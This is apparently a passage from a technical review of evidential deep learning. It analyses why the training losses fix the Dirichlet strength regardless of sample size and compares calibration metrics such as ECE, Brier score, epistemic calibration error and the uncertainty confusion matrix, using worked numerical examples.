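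Their last theorem adds the KL penalty and shows that, for any data source, there is some lambda and some input for which the output differs from the reference distribution. This result is weak because it leaves open whether a well-chosen lambda would work. The proof is more informative. It rewrites the penalized loss as a constrained problem in which lambda fixes the total epistemic uncertainty over all the training examples, which they call an uncertainty budget. Training can shift uncertainty between examples to reduce the loss, but the budget depends on lambda, not on how much the predictions would change on retraining.

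Jürgens and colleagues simulated a two-class problem with one input x to see how far the outputs are from the reference distribution in practice. The probability of the first class was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), and the training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, so this probability ranged from 0.5 to 0.9. They built the reference distribution from 100 resampled training sets at each of the sizes N = 100, 500 and 1,000. All the networks had two small hidden layers, and the penalized versions used lambda = 0.01.

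The outer loss without a penalty gave extremely narrow 95% intervals. With the penalty, the intervals were wider but still differed substantially from the reference, especially for inputs above 0.5, where there were no training data. The inner loss gave wider intervals in the plotted run, but another run on the same data could look very different. The distance between the learned and reference distributions stayed relatively high for values of lambda from 0 to 0.5, both inside and outside the training range. A regression simulation led to the same conclusions.

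In a second experiment they trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples for up to 15,000 epochs. With the unpenalized outer loss, the Beta parameters were still growing at the end, as one would expect if the minimum is a point mass. With the inner loss, the parameters varied widely between random starts. The penalty slowed the growth under the outer loss and reduced the variation under the inner loss, which supports their view that it mainly stabilizes training.

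### A target that ignores the sample size

Shen and colleagues go further and calculate the distribution that many evidential classifiers converge to. They write the losses of several methods as a single objective:

average over training examples of D(target for the label, output) + gamma × average over outliers of D(flat distribution, output)

D is the forward or reverse KL divergence, and gamma is zero for methods that use no outliers. For label c, the target is a Dirichlet distribution with alpha_c = 1 + T and every other parameter equal to 1. T is 1/lambda in belief matching and posterior networks, while in prior networks the user sets it directly.

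When the same kind of input can have different labels, the reverse divergence averages the parameters of the targets, as it does in prior networks, because the best compromise is the normalized geometric mean of the target densities. If class k has true probability p_k, the minimum is therefore at

alpha_k = 1 + T × p_k

The sample size does not appear in this formula. The table shows the result for an input whose true class probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

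| T | lambda | Dirichlet parameters | Predicted probability of the first class | Standard deviation | Aleatoric part (bits) | Epistemic part (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | (8, 3, 2) | 0.615 | 0.13 | 1.23 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | (71, 21, 11) | 0.689 | 0.045 | 1.17 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | (701, 201, 101) | 0.699 | 0.014 | 1.16 | 0.0014 |

With T = 10, the network still predicts 0.615 instead of 0.7 after unlimited data, because the flat prior keeps its full influence. The epistemic and aleatoric parts both depend on the user's choice of T, even though the aleatoric part should equal the entropy of the true class probabilities, which is fixed at 1.16 bits. A smaller lambda brings the prediction and the aleatoric part close to their correct values, but it also makes the network almost certain, even when it has seen few examples.

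The Dirichlet strength at this minimum is K + T. A network that memorizes one label per input has the same strength, since it outputs 1 + T for that class and 1 for each of the others. Vacuity is therefore the same whether a network has memorized a small training set or learned the true probabilities from unlimited data.

Shen and colleagues checked this on real data by training evidential models on samples of increasing size and measuring accuracy and average mutual information on a held-out test set. They focused on the 2019 prior network, belief matching and both kinds of posterior network. Accuracy rose with more training data, but mutual information stayed almost constant and never approached zero. Results were similar on artificial two-dimensional data. When they varied lambda instead, the aleatoric estimate changed with it.

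The formula for evidence in posterior networks includes the number of training examples, but the target set by their loss does not depend on that number. With the lambda of 0.00001 that Charpentier and colleagues chose, the target is 100,000 units of evidence for each input. The encoder can bring the evidence closer to this target by adjusting the features, and therefore the densities.

### Limits of the proofs

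The simple formula does not cover the original evidential classifier of Sensoy and colleagues, which is trained with a squared error. This error corresponds to a Gaussian likelihood. Shen and colleagues prove that a fixed target still exists for that likelihood, but the target is not a Dirichlet distribution and has no closed form. The loss they analyze also penalizes evidence for every class, while the original penalty exempts evidence for the true class.

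The coin example suggests that the original loss has much the same fault. With equal numbers of heads and tails, the loss is minimized at about 0.12 units of evidence for each side when lambda = 1, giving a vacuity of 0.89, and at about 24 units for each side when lambda = 0.01. Neither result depends on the number of tosses. If every toss has landed heads, the loss doesn't limit the evidence for heads, whether there has been one toss or a thousand. The evidence therefore depends on how noisy the labels are and how long training continues. For fair coins, the 2022 paper gives the related explanation that a concentrated distribution predicts hardly better than a flat one near even odds, so it has little benefit to offset the penalty.

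Shen and colleagues also found an error in the proofs of that paper. Bengs and colleagues had set the differential entropy of a point mass to zero, when it is minus infinity. A point mass therefore incurs an infinite KL penalty, so it cannot be optimal for any positive lambda. This invalidates the theorem that a small lambda leads to complete certainty at every sample size. It strengthens the theorem that too large a lambda prevents the distribution from converging to the truth, since any positive lambda prevents this when the loss has a fixed target.

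The fixed target describes the best possible output for inputs from the training distribution. Real networks may not reach it because they stop training early and have limited flexibility. The target also does not constrain the output for unfamiliar inputs when a method uses no outlier data. The theorem therefore does not rule out that evidential networks are good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and Shen and colleagues suggest interpreting the networks as detectors of such inputs.

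The reference distribution is limited in a different way, because it is a chosen standard that depends on the architecture, loss and optimizer of the retrained networks. Jürgens and colleagues say that it is not necessarily the true epistemic uncertainty, and someone who prefers a Bayesian posterior could reject it. However, any reasonable standard would make epistemic uncertainty depend on the amount of relevant data, so the result about the fixed target does not rely on this choice.

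### Two defences

Defenders of evidential learning can accept these theorems and still argue that many applications only need to rank inputs by uncertainty, which Jürgens and colleagues concede. They also hypothesize that the uncertainty scores behave like estimates of how dense the training data are in feature space.

Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, take this view for a model of clicks on search results. They treat the probability of a click as the product of two factors, an item's relevance and its position on the page, and learn a Beta distribution for each. They show that the likelihood is highest when every Beta distribution collapses to a point, as in the coin example. They keep the method as a heuristic, citing Meinert and colleagues, and discuss an entropy term as a common remedy.

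*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defends the loss as Bayesian inference, using a generalized version of Bayes' rule that raises the likelihood to a power τ. For a single label, the target is the same as before with τ in place of T, so with lambda = 0.01 the network treats each label as if it were 100 identical observations. The paper interprets the evidence for each input as pseudo-counts that the network learns to predict, and derives the squared-error loss in the same way by replacing the log-likelihood. The prior strength and the added terms of later variants then become explicit modelling choices.

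This explains where the loss comes from, but it does not make the pseudo-counts counts of actual observations. The exact update uses one label at a time, and lambda sets that label's weight. Liu and colleagues also cite the fall in mutual information as S grows, but this describes the effect of the network outputting more evidence, not receiving more data. They acknowledge that the method does not reduce epistemic uncertainty to zero even with infinite data, and interpret vacuity as distributional uncertainty instead.

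### A test against known counts

If rankings are enough, evidence should at least be higher for inputs the network has seen more often. Exact counts are rarely available for images, but they are for text. In *Decoupling Is Not Identification*, Wang (2026) trained small language models to predict the next character in *Moby-Dick* from the previous eight. Wang counted how often each of the 511,526 distinct eight-character contexts occurred in the training text, which had about a million characters.

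The main models had separate outputs for the mean prediction and the Dirichlet strength S, so a confident prediction could have either high or low evidence. One version used the usual evidential loss, with expected cross-entropy and a KL penalty. Another used ordinary cross-entropy and an extra loss that trained S to match the count. Wang withheld this extra loss for 20% of the contexts, though the models still learned to predict the characters that followed them. A third version used the standard form, alpha_k = e_k + 1.

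A frequent context may also be easier to predict, so Wang measured the rank correlation between S and the count after removing the effect of confidence. He also compared pairs of contexts with the same predicted character and nearly the same confidence, where one context had occurred at most twice and the other at least 20 times. The table gives the results for contexts without count labels, along with the AUROC for using vacuity to detect test contexts that never occurred in training.

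| Training | Accuracy | Rank correlation with count | Pairs in the right order | AUROC for unseen contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual evidential loss, separate S | 44.5% | 0.001 | 53% | 0.51 |
| Usual evidential loss, alpha_k = e_k + 1 | 48.9% | −0.036 | 55% | 0.52 |
| Cross-entropy with count labels | 48.3% | 0.201 | 82% | 0.77 |

When trained with the usual evidential loss, the separate output for S gave almost no information about exposure beyond what confidence already provided. The same output learned to rank contexts by exposure when it was trained on count labels, so the architecture was not the obstacle. The evidential loss has a fixed target, meaning that the same amount of evidence minimizes it for rare and common contexts, so S would not be expected to reflect exposure.

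Even with count labels, S was not an accurate estimate of the count. On the natural mix of contexts, most of which were rare, a constant guess had a lower error on the logarithmic scale (0.30) than the trained model (0.58). When common and rare contexts had equal weight, the trained model had the lower error, 1.03 compared with 1.67 for the constant guess.

Knowing the exposure also did not help identify wrong predictions. Wang sorted the predictions from most to least certain and averaged the error rate as more were included. Sorting by entropy gave an average of 0.283. Sorting by vacuity gave 0.515, about the same as the model's overall error rate and so no better than a random order. Fifty-six percent of the errors occurred in contexts the model had seen in training, where several characters could plausibly follow.

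The study covers only small models, a single novel, and selected contexts that were nearly always followed by the same character. Counting exact strings is also a narrow measure of familiarity, since a model can learn about a new string from similar ones. Still, the experiment contradicts the assumption that evidential training automatically makes S reflect the amount of supporting data.

### Errors that retraining does not reveal

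A model that matched the reference distribution would still miss part of the epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) divides a model's expected error into noise, variance and bias. Variance is how much predictions change with a new training set or random start, and bias is the error that remains after averaging over all these retrained models. Bias is epistemic because a better model or more data could remove it, but it does not show up in the spread of the predictions.

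Suppose the true mean at some input is 1.0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If weight decay or early stopping makes every retrained network predict about 0.7, with a scatter of 0.02, the reference distribution will be narrow but centered near 0.7 instead of 1.0. If the networks also learn the noise level, they will include the systematic error of 0.3 in it, giving an estimated standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32. Bias therefore makes the aleatoric estimate too high while leaving the epistemic estimate too low.

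Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this on an artificial curve that oscillates rapidly where there is little noise and is smooth where there is a lot. They built the reference distribution from 20 training sets with ten random starts each. These are some of their averages over the test inputs:

| Method | Epistemic variance, N = 100 | Epistemic variance, N = 500 | Bias, N = 100 | Bias, N = 500 |
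|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.084 | 0.044 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.190 | 0.119 |
| Evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.269 | 0.168 |

At N = 500 the evidential estimate agreed with the reference, but this looks like a coincidence. With five times as much data, the reference variance fell by two thirds while the evidential estimate more than quadrupled. The ensemble and dropout estimates fell, as the reference did, but were too small at both sizes. An ensemble trains all its members on the same data, so it measures only the variation due to random starts, not the effect of drawing a different training set.

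Resampling is easy when the data are artificial. For a large real dataset, Jiménez and colleagues approximated it by splitting the training data into 100 separate parts of 12,067 examples and training five networks on each part, for a total of 500. This procedure is useful for auditing a method but impractical as a replacement for one. The reference distribution it gives is for training sets of 12,067 examples rather than the full training set.

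*Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies that biased second-order models can still be useful, because they can be trusted locally if their epistemic uncertainty is calibrated. However, it also proves that the spread of a calibrated model cannot encode bias. It defines bias differently from Jiménez and colleagues, who measure it from the true distribution. *Can we trust our models?* instead averages around fixed model predictions to keep the mathematics tractable.

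Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking bias separately on held-out data and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. Treating them as lower bounds is reasonable for an ensemble, which leaves out some sources of variation, but unsafe for an evidential classifier, whose estimates can also be far too high. With T = 10, the standard deviation in the three-class example stays at 0.13 however much data the network receives.

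## Checking the calibration of the probabilities and of their spread

Since the training objective does not tie an evidential network's spread to the amount of data, users have to check a trained network's outputs on held-out examples. The usual check is calibration. A two-class model h is calibrated if, for every value p,

P(Y = 1 | h(X) = p) = p

The first class should occur in 80% of the cases where the model gives it a probability of 0.8. With more than two classes, researchers often check only whether the confidence, which is the probability of the predicted class, matches the accuracy.

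### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Few inputs receive exactly the same confidence, so evaluators sort the predictions into bins. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the mean confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

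ECE = sum over bins of (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, sorted into three bins.

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 120 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 400 | 280 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 400 | 340 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.06. The classifier is underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the last, and both gaps add to the ECE. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, is 0.10.

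The ECE depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin, errors in opposite directions cancel, and the ECE falls to 0.02, the gap between the mean confidence of 0.76 and the accuracy of 0.74. Splitting the middle bin would raise the ECE to 0.10 if that bin consisted of 200 predictions at 0.65 that are right 75% of the time and 200 at 0.75 that are right 65% of the time. Very small bins also add noise. In a bin of 25 predictions at 0.8, even a perfectly calibrated model has an average gap of about 0.06 between confidence and accuracy. The ECE converges to the true calibration error only as the numbers of both predictions and bins grow.

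Class balance also affects calibration results. If 90% of cases belong to one class, a model that ignores its input and always gives that class a probability of 0.9 has 90% accuracy and an ECE of zero. The ECE can also hide errors on a rare class. Suppose all predictions have a confidence of 0.95, and the model is right in 95% of the 900 cases where it predicts the common class but in only 55% of the 100 where it predicts the rare one. The ECE is 0.04, although the gap for the rare class is 0.40. A model that is calibrated on one population may also be miscalibrated on a test set with different class proportions. If a class makes up 10% of the original population, a case with a correct probability of 0.5 for that class would have a correct probability of 0.9 in a balanced test set.

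Classwise ECE bins the predicted probabilities for each class separately, which makes errors on a rare class easier to find. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) reports classwise and confidence ECE, along with the maximum error for each. Its models output sets of distributions, but it calculates the errors from one representative distribution per set. On that basis, Bayesian neural networks tended to be better calibrated than convolutional networks with dropout.

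### Brier score and log loss

Two other common scores need no bins. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the label, and the log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class c:

Brier score = sum of (p_k − y_k)²

log loss = −log p_c

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log loss. If a two-class model gives one class a probability of 0.8, the Brier score is 0.08 if that class is right and 1.28 if it is wrong. The Brier score cannot exceed 2, but the log loss has no upper limit, so a few confident errors can dominate its average. If the true class is given a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6, and at 0.0001 it is 9.2.

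The Brier score and log loss are strictly proper scoring rules, and both reward informative predictions as well as calibrated ones. In the example with 90% of cases in one class, the constant prediction has an average Brier score of 0.18, while a model that identified every case with certainty would score zero. Both models would have an ECE of zero. However, a worse value of either score is not enough to determine whether the probabilities are miscalibrated or just less informative.

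### Multiplying every parameter by 100

For an evidential classifier, p_k is the mean of the Dirichlet distribution, alpha_k/S. Evaluators normally calculate the ECE, Brier score and log loss from these means and the true labels, so the scores do not measure the Dirichlet strength S.

| | Original output | Every alpha_k multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet parameters | (6, 3, 1) | (600, 300, 100) |
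| Predicted probabilities | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Standard deviation for the first class | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Vacuity | 0.3 | 0.003 |

If all of a network's outputs changed in this way, its reliability diagram would stay the same, but its vacuity would fall a hundredfold on every input. A low ECE is therefore evidence that the predicted probabilities are calibrated, but not that the vacuity is.

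Averaging the squared error over the Dirichlet distribution, as in the original training loss, gives a score that depends on S. But *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* proves that, for smooth losses, the difference between this average and the loss at the mean shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(S + 1). The average squared error is also unsuitable for checking the distribution's width, because for a fixed mean it always decreases as S grows.

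Trained networks show a smaller version of the same effect. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* measured the average evidence on CIFAR-10 test images with and without the KL penalty on wrong-class evidence. The network output 283 units for the true class and 1.7 for all the others together with the penalty, and 1,123 and 49 without it. A Dirichlet distribution with these average amounts would give the true class almost the same probability in both cases, 0.96 with the penalty and 0.95 without, but its vacuity, or reported ignorance, would be about four times as high with the penalty (0.034 compared with 0.008).

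### Measured calibration of evidential classifiers

In *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, Yoon and Kim (2025) compared Brier scores on Dirty-MNIST, which adds artificially ambiguous digits to ordinary MNIST. The training set has 60,000 images of each kind, and 60,000 of the 70,000 test images are ambiguous. All methods used a small convolutional network.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Brier score |
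|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 83.9 | 2.38 |
| Dropout | 84.1 | 2.44 |
| DDU (softmax with a density estimate) | 84.1 | 2.35 |
| Original evidential network | 77.4 | 3.25 |
| I-EDL (weights the loss by Fisher information) | 83.5 | 2.74 |
| R-EDL (adjustable prior weight, no variance term) | 83.4 | 2.80 |
| DAEDL (adds a feature density) | 84.1 | 2.78 |
| F-EDL (flexible Dirichlet distribution) | 84.3 | 2.32 |

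A Brier score summed over classes cannot exceed 2, so these figures are probably averages over the ten classes, multiplied by 100. The original evidential network did worst, but its accuracy was also the lowest and varied by almost six percentage points between runs. The three Dirichlet variants below it are easier to compare with softmax because their accuracy was within about half a percentage point of softmax's. Their Brier scores were still 15% to 18% worse, so most of the difference must come from the probabilities themselves. This is a poor result for methods such as R-EDL, whose training loss includes the Brier score of the mean prediction.

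Yoon and Kim's own method, F-EDL, replaces the Dirichlet distribution with a mixture of Dirichlet distributions and adds a Brier term to the loss. It had the best score, though only slightly better than DDU's. Yoon and Kim did not include deep ensembles in the comparison.

Comparisons of ECE are less informative. Pandey and colleagues found that their repaired networks were mostly about as well calibrated on CIFAR-100 as plain evidential ones, and they left the general underconfidence of evidential models to future work. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) criticize evidential methods in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, but none of the nine kinds of model in their plot of accuracy against ECE on CIFAR-10 is an evidential classifier.

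The flat prior is one source of underconfidence because it lowers the top probability when there are many classes. In an example from *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, 100 units of evidence for one of 100 classes give it a probability of only about 0.5. If the network were always right in such cases, the calibration gap would be almost 0.5.

### A criterion for the whole distribution

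In *Can we trust our models?*, Arthur Hoarau proposes a stricter criterion for two-class problems, called epistemic calibration. It groups together the inputs for which a model outputs the same second-order distribution Q, and requires that

P(Y = 1 | output = Q) = mean of Q

Ordinary calibration groups inputs by the mean alone, so it can miss miscalibration when two distributions with the same mean have different error rates. Suppose a network outputs a Beta distribution with parameters (8, 2) for 500 inputs and (800, 200) for another 500. Both distributions have a mean of 0.8. If the first class occurs in 70% of the first group and 90% of the second, it occurs in 80% of all the inputs, and the network appears calibrated even though its mean is off by 10 percentage points in each group.

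| Output | Mean | Observed frequency | Variance | Expected squared error of a draw | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.0145 | 0.0245 | 0.01 |
| (800, 200) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0002 | 0.0102 | 0.01 |

The overall frequency is 80%, so the ECE is zero. The network is not epistemically calibrated, because neither group's frequency equals 0.8.

The last three columns correspond to a second form of the criterion, which Hoarau proves is equivalent. Draw a value of p at random from the output distribution and measure its squared distance from the observed frequency. The average of this squared error should equal the variance of the distribution, which Hoarau takes as the epistemic uncertainty. The expected epistemic calibration error (EECE) estimates how far a model departs from this. It represents the second-order distribution by a finite set of models, such as the members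 of an ensemble, and sorts inputs into bins by the predictions of all the models together:

EECE = sum over bins of (n_m / N) × | average over models of (frequency_m − prediction_m)² − variance_m |

Here prediction_m is one model's average prediction in the bin, and variance_m is the average variance between models. In the example, with one bin for each group, the EECE is 0.01.

Hoarau also proves that, for an epistemically calibrated model, the spread carries no information about the label beyond the mean. Among inputs with the same mean, the label frequency is therefore the same whether the distribution is wide or narrow. In the example above, the spread helps to predict the label only because the means are wrong. It follows that in a two-class problem, if vacuity helps to find errors among predictions with equal confidence, the network cannot be epistemically calibrated.

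### Why the criterion does not fix the width

The second form of the criterion appears to test the size of the epistemic uncertainty, but the proof of the equivalence relies on an identity that holds for every distribution:

expected squared error of a draw = variance + (frequency − mean)²

Subtracting the variance leaves only the squared gap between the frequency and the mean, so the two sides of the criterion are equal whenever the mean matches the frequency, however wide the distribution is. If the first class occurs in 80% of cases, the parameters (8, 2), (80, 20) and (800, 200) all satisfy the criterion.

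Multiplying every parameter by 100 would not change the true epistemic calibration error, because inputs that shared a distribution before would still share one, with the same mean and the same observed frequency. The spread affects the error only by determining which inputs are grouped together.

If a network gave every input the same Dirichlet strength, the mean would determine the whole distribution and this grouping would add nothing. The fixed target of the penalized evidential loss has the same strength for every input. With lambda = 0.01 and a true probability of 0.7, the target is (71, 31), whose mean is 0.696. The squared gap between the mean and the true probability is about 0.00002, so a network that matched the target would pass the check almost perfectly, even though its variance would be the same after a thousand training examples as after a million.

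Epistemic calibration is a stronger test of the mean than ECE because it can reveal errors that cancel out when wide and narrow distributions are pooled. Showing that the spread is right requires other evidence, such as the reference distribution from retraining or a check that the spread falls as the training set grows. Yoon and Kim ran the second check on CIFAR-10 with seven training sets of 500 to 50,000 images, and found that the original evidential network's average epistemic uncertainty on a fixed test set did not fall consistently.

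### Experiments with epistemic calibration

Hoarau tested Bayesian logistic regression, a Bayesian neural network with a Laplace approximation, deep ensembles, random forests, dropout and DropConnect, which switches off connections instead of units. Three other methods, based on distances or likelihoods, served as illustrations. Hoarau did not test evidential networks.

The first problem had two overlapping Gaussian classes, so the true probabilities were known. Bayesian logistic regression had almost perfect epistemic calibration, as expected when the best boundary between the classes is a straight line. Random forests were the worst of the six main methods. Their EECE fell from 0.07 with ten training points to 0.007 with more than 50, and rose almost tenfold as Hoarau added noise to the training inputs.

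For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Hoarau first compressed the images with an autoencoder, then trained ten separate two-class models on each dataset, one to distinguish each class from all the rest. The EECE used 100 bins. On MNIST it was 0.00, to two decimal places, for every main method except random forests, which had 0.01 or 0.02. These are the ranges across the ten CIFAR-10 tasks:

| Method | ECE | EECE |
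|---|---|---|
| DropConnect | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Dropout | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.03 to 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.01 to 0.19 | 0.00 to 0.24 |

Hoarau concludes that Bayesian logistic regression is poorly epistemically calibrated on complex data. That conclusion depends on one of the ten tasks, distinguishing trucks from everything else, where the EECE was 0.24, compared with 0.00 on the other nine.

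The low scores are also weaker evidence than they look, because only 10% of the images in each task belong to the target class. A model that ignored the image and always output 0.1 would have 90% accuracy and zero ECE and EECE. Most of the reported accuracies on CIFAR-10 are close to 90%. Several unrelated methods also have identical accuracies on all ten tasks, which looks like a copying error, so the table can't safely be used to compare methods of equal accuracy.

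Applying the EECE to an evidential network would pose a further problem, because an ensemble member makes predictions for all inputs but a Beta distribution only describes the possible values of p for a single input. Suppose a bin contains 1,000 inputs, the network outputs (8, 2) for each, and the observed frequency is exactly 0.8. If each simulated model draws p separately for every input, its average prediction in the bin is always close to 0.8, so the variation between models almost vanishes from the first term of the EECE. The result is about 0.0145, the full variance of the Beta distribution. If each simulated model uses the same draw for the whole bin, the result is zero.

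The illustrative methods suggest that this matters in practice. Hoarau simulated these by drawing predictions from a Gaussian distribution. One of them had an EECE of 0.14 on MNIST, despite an accuracy of at least 99% and an ECE of 0.01. The true epistemic calibration error cannot exceed the mean squared error of the mean prediction, which is at most a few hundredths here, so much of the 0.14 probably comes from the draws and the binning.

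### Testing sets of probabilities

Another way to test epistemic uncertainty is to treat the output as a credal set, a set of probability distributions that should contain the true one. For an ensemble, this set can be all the weighted averages of its members' predictions. If two members predict 0.6 and 0.9, the set is every probability from 0.6 to 0.9.

*On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) introduced a statistical test of whether some weighted average of a set of classifiers' predictions is calibrated, with the same weights for every input. Suppose the true probability is 0.8 for one input and 0.65 for another, and two classifiers predict 0.6 and 0.9 for both inputs. Both true values lie between the predictions, but no single weighting gives both, because the first requires a weight of one third on the lower prediction and the second requires five sixths.

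Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*, let the weights vary with the input. Their test checks whether the set contains a calibrated prediction. This is a weaker requirement than validity, which requires the set to contain the true distribution for each input. They test the weaker requirement because labels do not reveal the true probability for an individual input. The new test finds the weights by optimization. The older test estimated how large the calibration error would be by chance using predictions sampled at random from the set, which could make the chosen average look better calibrated than it was. They applied the new test to ensembles trained on real datasets.

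Unlike epistemic calibration, this kind of test can detect a distribution that is too narrow. A Dirichlet distribution gives some density to every possible set of class probabilities, so one would first have to restrict it, for example to its central 95% range. This range runs from 0.52 to 0.97 for (8, 2) and from 0.77 to 0.82 for (800, 200). If the true probability is 0.7, only the first range contains it. A range that is too wide would still pass, since 0 to 1 contains every possible answer. The test therefore also needs a measure of width, as the coverage of prediction intervals does.

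The width of a credal set is not a simple measure of ignorance either. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) points out that when a set is built from weighted averages of its sources, adding a source can widen the set but never narrow it. For example, if two ensemble members predict 0.6 and 0.9, adding a third that predicts 0.2 would widen the range to 0.2–0.9, even if the first two were right.

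### Whether the two uncertainty scores differ

Even a well-calibrated network may not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. If its aleatoric and epistemic scores rank inputs almost identically, the epistemic score provides little information beyond the aleatoric one.

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) examined the correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty on ImageNet. They estimated the true aleatoric uncertainty from labels that record several plausible answers for an image, and compared it with the epistemic part of the models' error. The two were positively correlated, so some correlation between the models' estimates of them is unavoidable. However, the correlation between those estimates was considerably higher, even after mild image corruption, which should raise epistemic uncertainty.

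For a Dirichlet distribution, the variance-based split that Yoon and Kim use shows how such a correlation can arise:

total = 1 − sum of p_k²

epistemic = total / (S + 1)

aleatoric = total × S / (S + 1)

The ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty is 1/S. If S is the same for every input, as at the fixed target, the two scores are proportional and their rank correlation is 1. The scores can rank inputs differently only if S varies between inputs, and even then they may not. When only one class has evidence, S also determines the mean. With ten classes, both scores then fall as that class's evidence grows beyond one unit.

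The CIFAR-10 experiments in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* suggest that ordinary evidential training comes close to this situation. They measured how well four scores from the same network separated CIFAR-10 images from six other image collections, on a scale where 100 is perfect. For the original evidential network, the results for the top probability, vacuity, differential entropy and mutual information were within 0.03 points of each other on every collection. The four scores contain nearly the same information because there is so little evidence for the wrong classes.

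Removing the KL penalty from R-EDL raised the average wrong-class evidence from 0.6 to 32 units. On house numbers, vacuity and the top probability both scored 85.0 with the penalty; without it, vacuity scored 89.9 and the top probability 87.8. The penalty is supposed to make evidence trustworthy, but it also removes much of what vacuity could add to the top probability.

Ambiguous inputs provide a more direct test. If a model clearly separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, ambiguous images should have low epistemic uncertainty when the training set contained similar ones. On Dirty-MNIST, Yoon and Kim found that the original evidential network's epistemic scores for ambiguous digits overlapped heavily with its scores for pictures of clothing, which it had never seen. Some clean digits also had high scores. F-EDL separated the three groups much better, but Yoon and Kim acknowledge that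 it does not fully separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) reports a more favourable result for non-specificity, which measures the size of the credal set. In six kinds of model tested on CIFAR-10, including an evidential classifier, the entropy of the mean prediction closely followed confidence. Non-specificity was almost unrelated to confidence. It therefore contains information that confidence does not, but random numbers would also be unrelated to confidence. Showing that the extra information concerns ignorance would require comparing non-specificity with something known about the data, such as how many similar examples the network had seen.

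## The uncertainty confusion matrix and rejection of uncertain predictions

Uncertainty scores are often used to decide which predictions to accept and which to pass to a person. The uncertainty confusion matrix shows how many errors such a rule would catch, which calibration metrics do not show because they average over groups of predictions. To build the matrix, an evaluator marks each prediction as uncertain if its score exceeds a threshold and as certain otherwise, then checks it against the true label.

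### Four counts and two sets of names

*Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation* (Mukhoti and Gal, 2018) built the matrix for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Mukhoti and Gal divided each image into 4 × 4-pixel patches, and called a patch accurate if more than half of its pixels had the right label and uncertain if its average uncertainty exceeded the threshold. *Objective Evaluation of Deep Uncertainty Predictions for COVID-19 Detection* (Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues, 2020) used the same four counts for whole chest X-rays. It named the counts after those in the ordinary confusion matrix, treating an error as the condition to detect and an "uncertain" mark as a positive test.

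| Prediction | Mark | Mukhoti and Gal | Asgharnezhad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Certain | Accurate and certain | True certainty (TC) |
| Correct | Uncertain | Accurate and uncertain | False uncertainty (FU) |
| Wrong | Certain | Inaccurate and certain | False certainty (FC) |
| Wrong | Uncertain | Inaccurate and uncertain | True uncertainty (TU) |

Five measures summarize the counts:

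uncertainty accuracy = (TC + TU) / (TC + FU + FC + TU)

uncertainty sensitivity = TU / (TU + FC)

uncertainty specificity = TC / (TC + FU)

uncertainty precision = TU / (TU + FU)

probability of being right when certain = TC / (TC + FC)

Mukhoti and Gal reported the first, second and last of these. They call uncertainty accuracy PAvPU, short for "patch accuracy versus patch uncertainty". Asgharnezhad and colleagues added specificity and precision but left out the probability of being right when certain.

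Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions, of which 100 are wrong. It flags 150 as uncertain, including 70 of the wrong ones.

| | Certain | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 820 | 80 | 900 |
| Wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The next table compares this network with two alternatives that make the same predictions but ignore the uncertainty score.

| Measure | Network | Flags nothing | Flags 150 at random |
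|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty accuracy | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Uncertainty sensitivity | 0.70 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Uncertainty specificity | 0.91 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Uncertainty precision | 0.47 | undefined | 0.10 |
| Right when certain | 0.965 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

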